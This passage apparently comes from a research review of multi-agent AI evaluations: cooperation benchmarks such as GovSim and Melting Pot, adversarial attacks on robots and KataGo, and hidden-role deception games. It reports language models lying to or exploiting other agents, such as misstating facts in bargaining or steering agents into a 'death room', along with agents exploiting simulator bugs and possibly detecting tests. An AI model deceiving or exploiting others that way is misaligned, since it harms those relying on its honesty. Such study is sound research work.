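- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
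- T > R ("greed"), or P > S ("fear"), or both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players have two motives to defect, greed and fear. In Chicken, the only motive is greed, because players are tempted to exploit a cooperator but mutual defection is the worst result for everyone. In Stag Hunt, players defect only out of fear, since cooperating together is best for each player but cooperating alone earns nothing. The orchard game, with R = 9, T = 10, S = 6 and P = 7, is a prisoner's dilemma spread over three steps.

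### One choice spread over a thousand steps

Cooperating is a single move in the table, but in a fishery or on a road it is a long course of action that an agent has to learn. Leibo and colleagues built games called *sequential social dilemmas* to study this. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam. Hitting the other agent twice earns no points but removes it for a set time, leaving the shooter alone with the apples.

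No action in Gathering is labelled "defect", so the researchers inferred defection from how often each policy fired its beam. In general, they choose a measure of behaviour α(π) and two thresholds, and count a policy π as cooperative if α(π) < α_c and as defecting if α(π) > α_d. They then pair the two kinds of policy in every combination and use the average returns as R, T, S and P. If these satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

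In Gathering, agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Most versions of the game that turned out to be social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas.

In the same experiments, a low firing rate could have causes other than peacefulness. Agents with larger neural networks fired more, and Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples. Some agents that seemed cooperative may therefore have fired less because they hadn't learned to aim well. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it. There, larger networks made agents more cooperative, since hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A payoff table can't show this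 difference between the games, because both can produce a prisoner's dilemma.

Restraint in harvesting is just as ambiguous. In Commons Harvest, a later game, a patch of apples stops regrowing once agents have stripped it. An agent that leaves the last apple may be preserving the patch, or it may be slow, avoiding a rival, or unable to see the apple. A tester could check by making the patch regrow even after agents strip it. An agent that had been preserving the patch would start taking the last apple once it learned the new rule.

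### Melting Pot: familiar places, unfamiliar partners

*Melting Pot* applies the idea of held-out partners to conflicts of interest. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version in which a test runs as follows.

1. The designers build a *substrate*, the physical part of the world: the map, the objects and the rules. The first release had 21, for 2 to 16 players.
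2. They train a *background population* of bots for it, often with special rewards that produce a particular habit. In Clean Up, where berries grow only if someone cleans a river, one bot cleans only when others do.
3. The researchers under test train their own agents in the same substrate for as long as they like, but never with those bots.
4. The program mixes the two groups. In *resident* mode the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. In *visitor* mode they are the minority and may have to fit in with the strangers' habits. A third mode fills every place with copies of a single tested agent, to see what happens if everyone behaves like that.
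5. The agents play without any further learning, and the program averages the returns of the tested agents.

If c_i is 1 for a tested agent and 0 for a bot, and there are m tested agents, the score is

R̄ = (1/m) Σ_i c_i E[R_i].

This formula leaves out the bots' returns, so an agent can score well by exploiting generous bots. A high score means that an agent did well for itself among unfamiliar bots, which requires cooperation in only some games. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the bots' returns separately, as a sign of how the agents might affect people.

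The two measures can rank agents differently. The researchers trained some agents on their own reward and others, called "prosocial", on the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower. In Stag Hunt, for example, prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish versions in training but much worse in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. The bots also earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents.

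Melting Pot therefore tests whether an agent can handle new partners in an environment it already knows. It does not test new environments, since a policy trained in one can't run in another. The original suite also left out communication in language and turn-based games, and its unfamiliar partners were all bots whose behaviour the designers had anticipated. Melting Pot 2.0 expanded the suite to 50 environments and over 256 scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023), but it still uses bots rather than people as partners.

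### Language models at a shared lake

Language models can read the rules of a new game and talk to each other, which removes two of those limits. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of one model share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program then reveals the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. If the lake starts full, each agent can catch 10 tons a month and the stock will still recover to 100 tons. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

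The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6, so the order of these three could be due to chance. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never sustained it that long. In several cases each agent collected 20 tons in total, which means the five agents emptied the lake in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues found evidence of poor reasoning behind what looks like greed. They tested the models separately on parts of the task, and a model's accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. They also added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Survival rose by four months on average. They call this *universalisation*, after the moral question "What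 if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models had trouble calculating. A test that gave agents the limit without mentioning everyone else would show which part helped.

Without discussion, agents that could otherwise sustain the resource overused it by 22% more. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

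Selfish agents can survive for a long time in GovSim, because an agent that destroys the lake's fish stock in January catches nothing in February. The results are therefore better evidence of whether 2024 models could foresee a collapse than of whether they cared for each other. Those models are now far out of date, but researchers still build on the environment, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

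### The Concordia contest

Concordia carries Melting Pot's protocol over to language. It is a text simulator in which a program called the game master takes each agent's attempted action, works out the result and describes it to the agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a 2024 contest with five settings:

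- friends choosing a pub, which may turn out to be closed;
- fruit merchants haggling over prices;
- workers deciding whether to strike;
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders;
- a reality show whose contestants play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The contest's 25 teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 held-out scenarios with unfamiliar characters, again as majority and as minority. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams could change only the harness. This stopped richer teams from winning by paying for a better model.

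The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score (0) to the highest (1). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline agent. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required agents to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Because the labels came first, this is reasonable evidence that the scenarios demand those skills.

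It is harder to say why agents failed. The small model sometimes lost track of its task or produced irrelevant text, so an agent that didn't support the strike may have forgotten about it rather than chosen to break it. Several participants also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, so their agents had probably overfitted to them. The average covers only one model and 14 scenarios, so it can't be used to estimate how well language models in general cooperate, and certainly not today's models.

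### Hundreds of agents and the users who choose them

Hundreds of assistants that share an online service usually can't hold a meeting as five agents can, and their users won't approve each request. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of situation by asking a model for a strategy once instead of asking it for every move. The prompt asked for either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude, using several synonyms for each. The model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini together produced 9,216 programs for three games of 20 rounds. A developer can read such a program before anyone uses it, which is an advantage over a model that decides move by move.

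The simplest of the three is the public goods game. Each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all n players. If n_c players contribute, the payoff is

π_i = 2n_c / n + (1 if player i keeps its point).

In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows, much as in GovSim.

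Willis and colleagues then simulated *cultural evolution* among 512 users, each with a preferred model and attitude. In every generation, the users' programs play in groups. Each user i then looks at a random other user j and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(π_j − π_i)),

where π_i and π_j are their payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the payoffs are equal, the chance of copying is 50%, and with the largest possible gap it is about 73%. A few users also switch at random. The table shows the situation after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total reward the game allows and 100% at the highest.

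| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | "Collective" users, groups of 4 | "Collective" users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish assistants took over in the large groups, and nearly everyone ended up worse off. Much of this follows from the payoffs. A player who contributes 1 point in a public goods game gets 0.5 back in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Large groups of people face the same problem, so the collapse isn't unique to language models.

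The models interpret the instructions differently. Averaged over every possible history of a short public goods game, Claude's collective programs contributed 68% of the time and Gemini's 39%. In the common pool game with 64 players, a group made up entirely of Gemini's collective programs reached only about 50% welfare. Users who ask for a considerate assistant may therefore get very different behaviour depending on the model. Groups can also cooperate too much. In the collective risk game, contributions beyond the threshold are wasted, and groups made up only of collective programs contributed more than was needed.

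The simulation leaves out communication, reputation and the cost of switching, and its users care only about payoffs. The three models are small, and Willis and colleagues ran them with low reasoning effort. They present the results as signs of risk rather than forecasts, which seems right. A company that expects many assistants to use one service could still conclude that it needs rules or limits on use, because users who copy whatever earns the highest payoff will not show restraint on their own.

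### Prisoner's dilemmas about weapons and elections

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose when a game's story is about something dangerous, rather than the apples, fish and points of the games so far. They started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible AI harms. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involve several parties with their own interests, matched them to six simple two-player games and wrote a story for each match. After filtering, 1,535 scenarios remained, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken and 317 Stag Hunts.

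In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Each model reads the story from both sides and makes both decisions. The outcome counts as a success if the two decisions give the highest total payoff. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose deployment.

Across 15 models, this happened in 61% of cases. The average was 77% in Chicken, 57% in Stag Hunt and 47% in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choosing at random would both cooperate 25% of the time. The models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, Gemini 3 Pro 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Llama 3.2, which has only 3 billion parameters, reached 77%.

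General ability, then, does not predict success here as it did in GovSim. One likely reason is that restraint in GovSim's fishing task also benefits a far-sighted selfish agent, whereas cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma never does. Better reasoning helps a model see that the fish will run out, but also that it would gain by defecting in the dilemma.

Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the results by adding an institution to the story. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player raised the success rate by 31 percentage points, averaged over six models, but this may mainly show that models take advice. Contracts and messages had mixed effects. In Chicken, models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

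There are two reasons to be cautious about the 61% figure. First, GPT-5.1 sorted, wrote and filtered the scenarios, and human annotators checked only 30 of them. Second, the score counts only the two players' payoffs, so two firms that both keep their prices high would count as cooperating, even though they do so at their customers' expense.

### The same payoffs with a different story

According to game theory, a player's choice should depend on the payoffs and not on the story around the game. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old models. They combined four games with five stories, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model.

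The story affected GPT-3.5's choices more than the game did, while the reverse was true of GPT-4, which mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma. But in the story about friends, GPT-4 always cooperated, whatever the payoffs.

Later results are mostly similar. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that replacing a business story with one about friends raises cooperation by 0.307 on a scale from 0 to 1. It recalculates published results instead of running new tests, and its games and stories match those of Lorè and Heydari, so it probably isn't independent evidence. GT-HarmBench is independent and covers much newer models. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, success in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. With only the numbers and no stories, the models reached mutual defection in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.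 The models again differed, with several losing 15 to 30 points when the numbers were added and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changing.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) is a partial counter-example. It retold a public goods game as a community project and reports no significant change in the main behaviour. A Llama model gave about 94% of its tokens in both versions, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, still tended to free-ride. However, the share of free riders among the o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The community-project version was run only once, so the drop could be chance, but these results are weak evidence that the story made no difference.

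How the partner is described can matter as much as the setting. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the researchers told models how similar the other player was to them. In a version with larger benefits from cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma models almost always cooperated once the stated similarity reached 10% to 30%. A GPT model did not respond to the stated similarity.

A framing effect can be a reasonable response to the prompt. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice in the story about friends, it answered that the friendship was worth more than the points. Many people would agree, and if so, the story changed what was at stake even though the numbers stayed the same. Even if the effect is reasonable, a cooperation rate describes a model's behaviour only under a particular wording. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness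 Audits* (2026) therefore compares neutral, moralised and risk-focused wordings of one prisoner's dilemma, and also varies how the prompt presents earlier rounds. The bare payoff table may be the least useful wording for predicting how deployed agents will behave, since real tasks nearly always come with a story.

### Whole games or separate properties

Some researchers who study cooperation between AI systems have concluded that another prisoner's dilemma experiment is unlikely to help, partly because they consider the games too simple. A choice is easy to label as cooperative when there are two options and known payoffs, but real negotiations have neither. In richer scenarios, such as those in the Concordia contest, it is hard to distinguish a lack of cooperation from a lack of general ability.

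They also point to framing and to the presence of these games in models' training data. GPT-4 showed signs of the latter in Lorè and Heydari's study when it labelled a Stag Hunt "a classic example of the prisoner's dilemma". A model that recognises a textbook problem may give the textbook's answer but behave differently in a dispute over a delivery contract with the same payoffs.

The next objection is that language models may not pursue their goals well enough for "cooperate" and "defect" to mean much. In one of Lorè and Heydari's games, cooperation always earns more, but GPT-3.5 defected after wrongly reasoning that 2 points were more than 3. An equally confused model could cooperate by accident, and a developer might take that as a sign of safety. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2025, because the coding agents that wrote and revised their own Overcooked programs in late 2026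 could clearly work towards a goal over many steps.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in only 0.34% of cases, but that method misses anything a model does not write down.

The same researchers propose testing separate properties of an agent instead, including what drives it (such as altruism, spite or patience), how well it understands other agents, whether it communicates honestly and keeps commitments, how it treats social norms, and how skilled it is at strategy. Some studies would measure how strongly an agent has a property, and others would test how that property affects the results when agents interact. To measure promise-keeping, for instance, a tester could write a hundred short tasks in which the agent gains by breaking a promise, vary the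 story and the size of the gain, and count how often the agent keeps its promise.

With this approach, no single wording decides the result, and failures are easier to explain. In an early example, the reasoning problems that accompanied GovSim revealed a likely reason for the collapse of the fisheries, which the survival rate alone could not. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also found some evidence, with multiple-choice questions, that measured tendencies carry over to new tasks.

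But each agent's properties aren't enough to predict what a group will do. Prosociality sounds desirable, but it made agents in Melting Pot easy to exploit when defectors were around. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, large groups had bad outcomes because users kept switching to whatever gave them higher payoffs, which no test of a single assistant would have revealed. A list of properties can also omit something important, and nobody would notice until the agents interacted.

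Whole scenarios are therefore still necessary, but they are more useful for checking predictions than for producing cooperation scores, and the researchers who made the proposal accept them in that role. A tester might first measure how a model responds to partners who break agreements, then predict how long its fishery will survive after a greedy newcomer arrives, and only then run the simulation. If the prediction fails, either the measurement was wrong or the list of properties was incomplete. Without a prediction, a tester who sees a survival rate of 53.3% can't tell whether the model was greedy, bad at arithmetic or unlucky.

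## Tests of competition, attack and deception

Agents have no reason to cooperate when their interests are fully opposed, as in the version of the orchard where each receives its own apples minus the other's. Researchers use such games to find out what agents learn when competing, and how badly a well-chosen opponent can beat them. If the agents can talk, they can also win by lying.

### Hide-and-seek

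In competitive self-play, an agent's opponent improves whenever the agent does, so the task keeps getting harder without anyone redesigning it. The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step the hiders receive +1 if they are all hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

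The teams went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used the ramps to get over the walls of the shelters.
4. About 10 million episodes later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before the seekers could move.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
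6. Hiders locked every box before they built their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth, "box surfing", depended on a quirk of the simulation. An agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it moved the box too. Some hiders also ran out of the play area behind boxes. Competition rewards any behaviour that beats the opponent, whether it uses a ramp or a mistake in the simulated physics.

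Reward was a poor measure of this progress, because a team's score can stay flat or fall while both teams improve. Baker and colleagues therefore retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same bodies and objects, and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

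On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, the pretrained agents ended level with the agents trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly. This is surprising, since hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. The researchers suspect that the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving the world but couldn't reuse their skills. Most of the comparisons rest on three training runs, so the small differences are weak evidence. The networks were tiny by current standards, with 1.6 million parameters, and had learned only this one game, so we can't infer much about language models from their limited transfer.

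### How much a best-responding opponent can win

An agent that beats its training rival may still lose to a different one. *Exploitability* measures the worst case. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let u(π′, π) be the expected payoff to an opponent that uses policy π′ against policy π. Let v be the payoff that the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

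expl(π) = max_{π′} u(π′, π) − v.

The π′ that reaches the maximum is the *best response* to π. If the exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better than it would against perfect play. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a form that also works for N players. It averages how much each player could gain by being the only one to switch policy:

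e(π) = (1/N) Σ_i [ max_{π′_i} u_i(π′_i, π_{−i}) − u_i(π) ],

where π_{−i} stands for the policies of everyone except player i. This is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so that v = 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent's expected payoffs are:

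- rock: ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0;
- paper: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = ¼;
- scissors: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −¼.

Mixing the moves can't help the opponent, because a mixture earns an average of these three numbers. The best response is to play paper every time, so the exploitability is ¼, or 25 points per 100 rounds. If both players use this policy, each could gain ¼ by switching to paper, so the second formula gives the same answer. A policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

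Suppose a tester has a pool of 100 opponents, of which 99 always play scissors and one always plays paper. A policy that always plays rock wins 99% of its games, yet its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game. The unexploitable policy wins only a third of its games against the same pool. Win rate is an average over the opponents the tester included, while exploitability depends on whichever possible opponent does best against the policy. The result against the pool's most successful member gives a lower bound on exploitability, but no pool result can show that exploitability is low.

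A computer can calculate the best response to a fixed policy exactly in small games, but in large ones it would have to search the whole tree of possible games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed training an opponent against the policy instead and using its winnings to estimate how exploitable the policy is. The estimate can be too low if the opponent misses a weakness. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied a similar method to Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Attackers earned about 1.0 unit per round against a barely trained Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. An attacker that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Solly probably became harder to exploit, though the attackers may also have been too weak to find its remaining flaws.

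Language models can be exploited even in simple games. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. The study used half of each model's replies to choose an opponent's move and the other half to measure what that move earned. The opponent's gain ranged from 15.9% of its equilibrium payoff against Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56.2% against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When the models had access to a randomiser, the gain fell for all six, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 it dropped from 25.8% to about zero. Much of the weakness therefore came from difficulty acting randomly, which a simple tool can largely fix.

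### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to beat one particular agent, the "victim". A victim that no longer learns is part of the environment, as the Go program Pachi was in the first release of Gym, so any ordinary learning algorithm can search for its weaknesses.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play. In one contest, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The attackers could see the runner's actions but not the inside of its network, and they trained their blocker for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner. Their blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It never stood up, but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

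Unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random, or did not move at all, won less than 1% of these contests. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary the blinded runner won 99% of the time. The adversary therefore won because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

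The attack was less effective in other contests. In sumo wrestling, where the adversary loses if it falls, it won 62% and 45% of bouts against two of the three humanoid victims, fewer than ordinary opponents won. It did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the adversary has fewer joints to confuse the victim with. A four-legged robot is also less likely to fall over, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of joints is the cause.

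They also tried the obvious defence of training the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But repeating the attack on the improved runner produced a new adversary that won at least as often as the first had originally, by tripping the runner up. Tripping is at least an attack that a person would understand, so the defence did remove the stranger weakness. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) later reported that retraining against stronger adversaries made victims much more resilient to attacks from several algorithms. The quality of the adversary matters because a victim can overfit to a weak one, as *Keep on Going* (2025) warns in work on humanoid robots.

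### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were worse than humans at their sports, which may be why they lost. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that explanation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary started with a random network and played only against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

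The first adversary won 99.9% of its games on a technicality when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a much deeper weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The attack took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

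The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. Its wins over KataGo are therefore evidence about KataGo's robustness, whereas wins by a stronger program would not be. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them. KataGo's internal activity differed sharply between the two positions in a few parts of one layer, and later training on such positions changed the same parts. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an enormous advantage.

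KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, the adversary and the victim took turns to improve over nine rounds. The other was a Go program built around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. The table shows how often ring-based attacks won. A visit is one step of the program's search before a move, and about 64 are enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

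| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

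The attacks differ from row to row, so the numbers don't show whether KataGo became more robust or less between 2023 and 2024. More search usually helps KataGo against a given attack. The attacker that beat the December 2023 version 65% of the time at 4,096 visits won 27% of the time at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

The defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced and made new attacks require more computing power, but none of them removed the vulnerability. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the victim's computing power, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A separate attack on the December 2023 version won 91% of games at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

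The transformer program also failed, so the network type is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They did not test methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or the methods behind the best poker programs, which may be more robust.

One clear counterexample, KataGo, is enough to show that high average strength in a learned system doesn't guarantee a good worst case. Go should have been a favourable case, since KataGo is far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. But KataGo's trouble with rings and the attacker's 97% win rate don't predict how a trading agent would fail, or how often, so finding out how exploitable another system is requires attacking that system.

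*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, in a bargaining game against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. Sometimes it misstated which player's hand was dominant and proposed a split in its own favour. When the small model was trained the same way against agents that had learned to return cooperation and punish defection, it failed to exploit them and learned to cooperate with them.

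### Games of hidden roles

The small model learned to lie because lying was rewarded, but some games assign players roles that depend on lying. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) describes a five-player version of Avalon with three Good players and two Evil ones. The Evil players know each other, while most of the Good players know only their own role. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission, and the players discuss the team and vote on it. Each member of an approved team then secretly chooses whether the mission succeeds or fails. Good players must choose success, so an Evil player has to persuade the others to accept it on a team, sabotage the mission and avoid blame. Werewolf, also called Mafia, has a similar hidden minority that kills other players.

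In Among Us, crewmates do jobs around a map while impostors try to kill them unseen, and everyone meets to discuss who to eject. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2. Impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and rarely told outright lies. They became more deceptive under social pressure, but deception had no reliable link to winning. Crews won more often when they ejected more players, while the amount of talk made almost no difference.

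Llama 3.2 is an old model, and newer ones may lie more skilfully. Still, the study shows why a win rate is a poor measure of deception: impostors may win because there are many of them, or because the crew votes badly. Partly for this reason, *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, labels individual statements as deceptive or honest. Such labels have weaknesses too. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf dialogue in Chinese, acknowledges that its rating categories have not been validated by earlier research as measures of deception. Ratings from games between models are also only relative, so they can't show how well a model deceives compared with a human, as *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out.

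Earlier experiments summarised by Milkowski and Weninger found that reasoning models were often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Models can also improve with practice. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote itself a guide to Werewolf, with advice such as "I should build a consistent persona before I start lying", and the guide improved its later play.

### Ability to deceive and tendency to deceive

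One objection to these games is that they measure whether a model can deceive, not whether it tends to. A model playing a werewolf has to hide its role to play well, and a person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest at work. Data from Among Us support this objection by showing that lying in the game depends heavily on the assigned role. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which collected statements from Among Us games to test lie detectors, found that crewmates rarely lied. The paper obtained its 1,616 examples of lying crewmates only by instructing the models to state particular falsehoods.

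The rules don't fully explain lying, though, because agents also lied when nobody asked them to. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) tested this in a game about a shared environment, where agents declared what they would do next and could attack each other. When the agents did not have permission to lie, 44% of their declarations were false, compared with 65% when they did. The 44% probably overstates the lying, because an agent that announced an attack and then held back also counted as deceptive, even if it had changed its mind.

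The most useful test of the objection is a game with no deceptive role. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) placed four agents in front of four rooms, three with food and one "death room". One agent learns which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then choose. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents in the same food room get 1 point each, and a larger group gets nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses 1 point.

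If everyone avoids the death room and spreads out, the group earns 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points. If one agent dies and each of the others has a room to itself, the group earns 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. The group therefore does better when the informed agent is honest. That agent can still get its 2 points after telling the truth, but it has more competition for a room to itself.

Across eight models and 392 runs, the informed agent behaved deceptively 73% of the time. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition of deception is broad and includes keeping quiet, which made up most of Grok's total. But most people would call it deception to propose the death room to another agent, which Opus 5 did in 90% of its runs and Fable 5 in 82%.

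These rates still don't measure how often the models would deceive in deployment. Every agent is told to maximise its score, and the prompt describes the informed agent's knowledge as secret. A model could reasonably take this as an invitation to keep it secret. When Casey and colleagues added that the death room was permanently fatal, only Opus 5's rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%. Perhaps the models didn't care about the harm, or perhaps they saw a game in which "fatal" still meant that someone else lost a few points.

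Another small change, letting all the agents know that one of them was informed but not which one, had a much larger effect. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Opus 5, but stayed high in Fable 5 and Grok. Outright false statements became more common, appearing in 42 runs instead of one, mostly because other agents now asked informed agents about the information, and those that could previously keep quiet denied having it.

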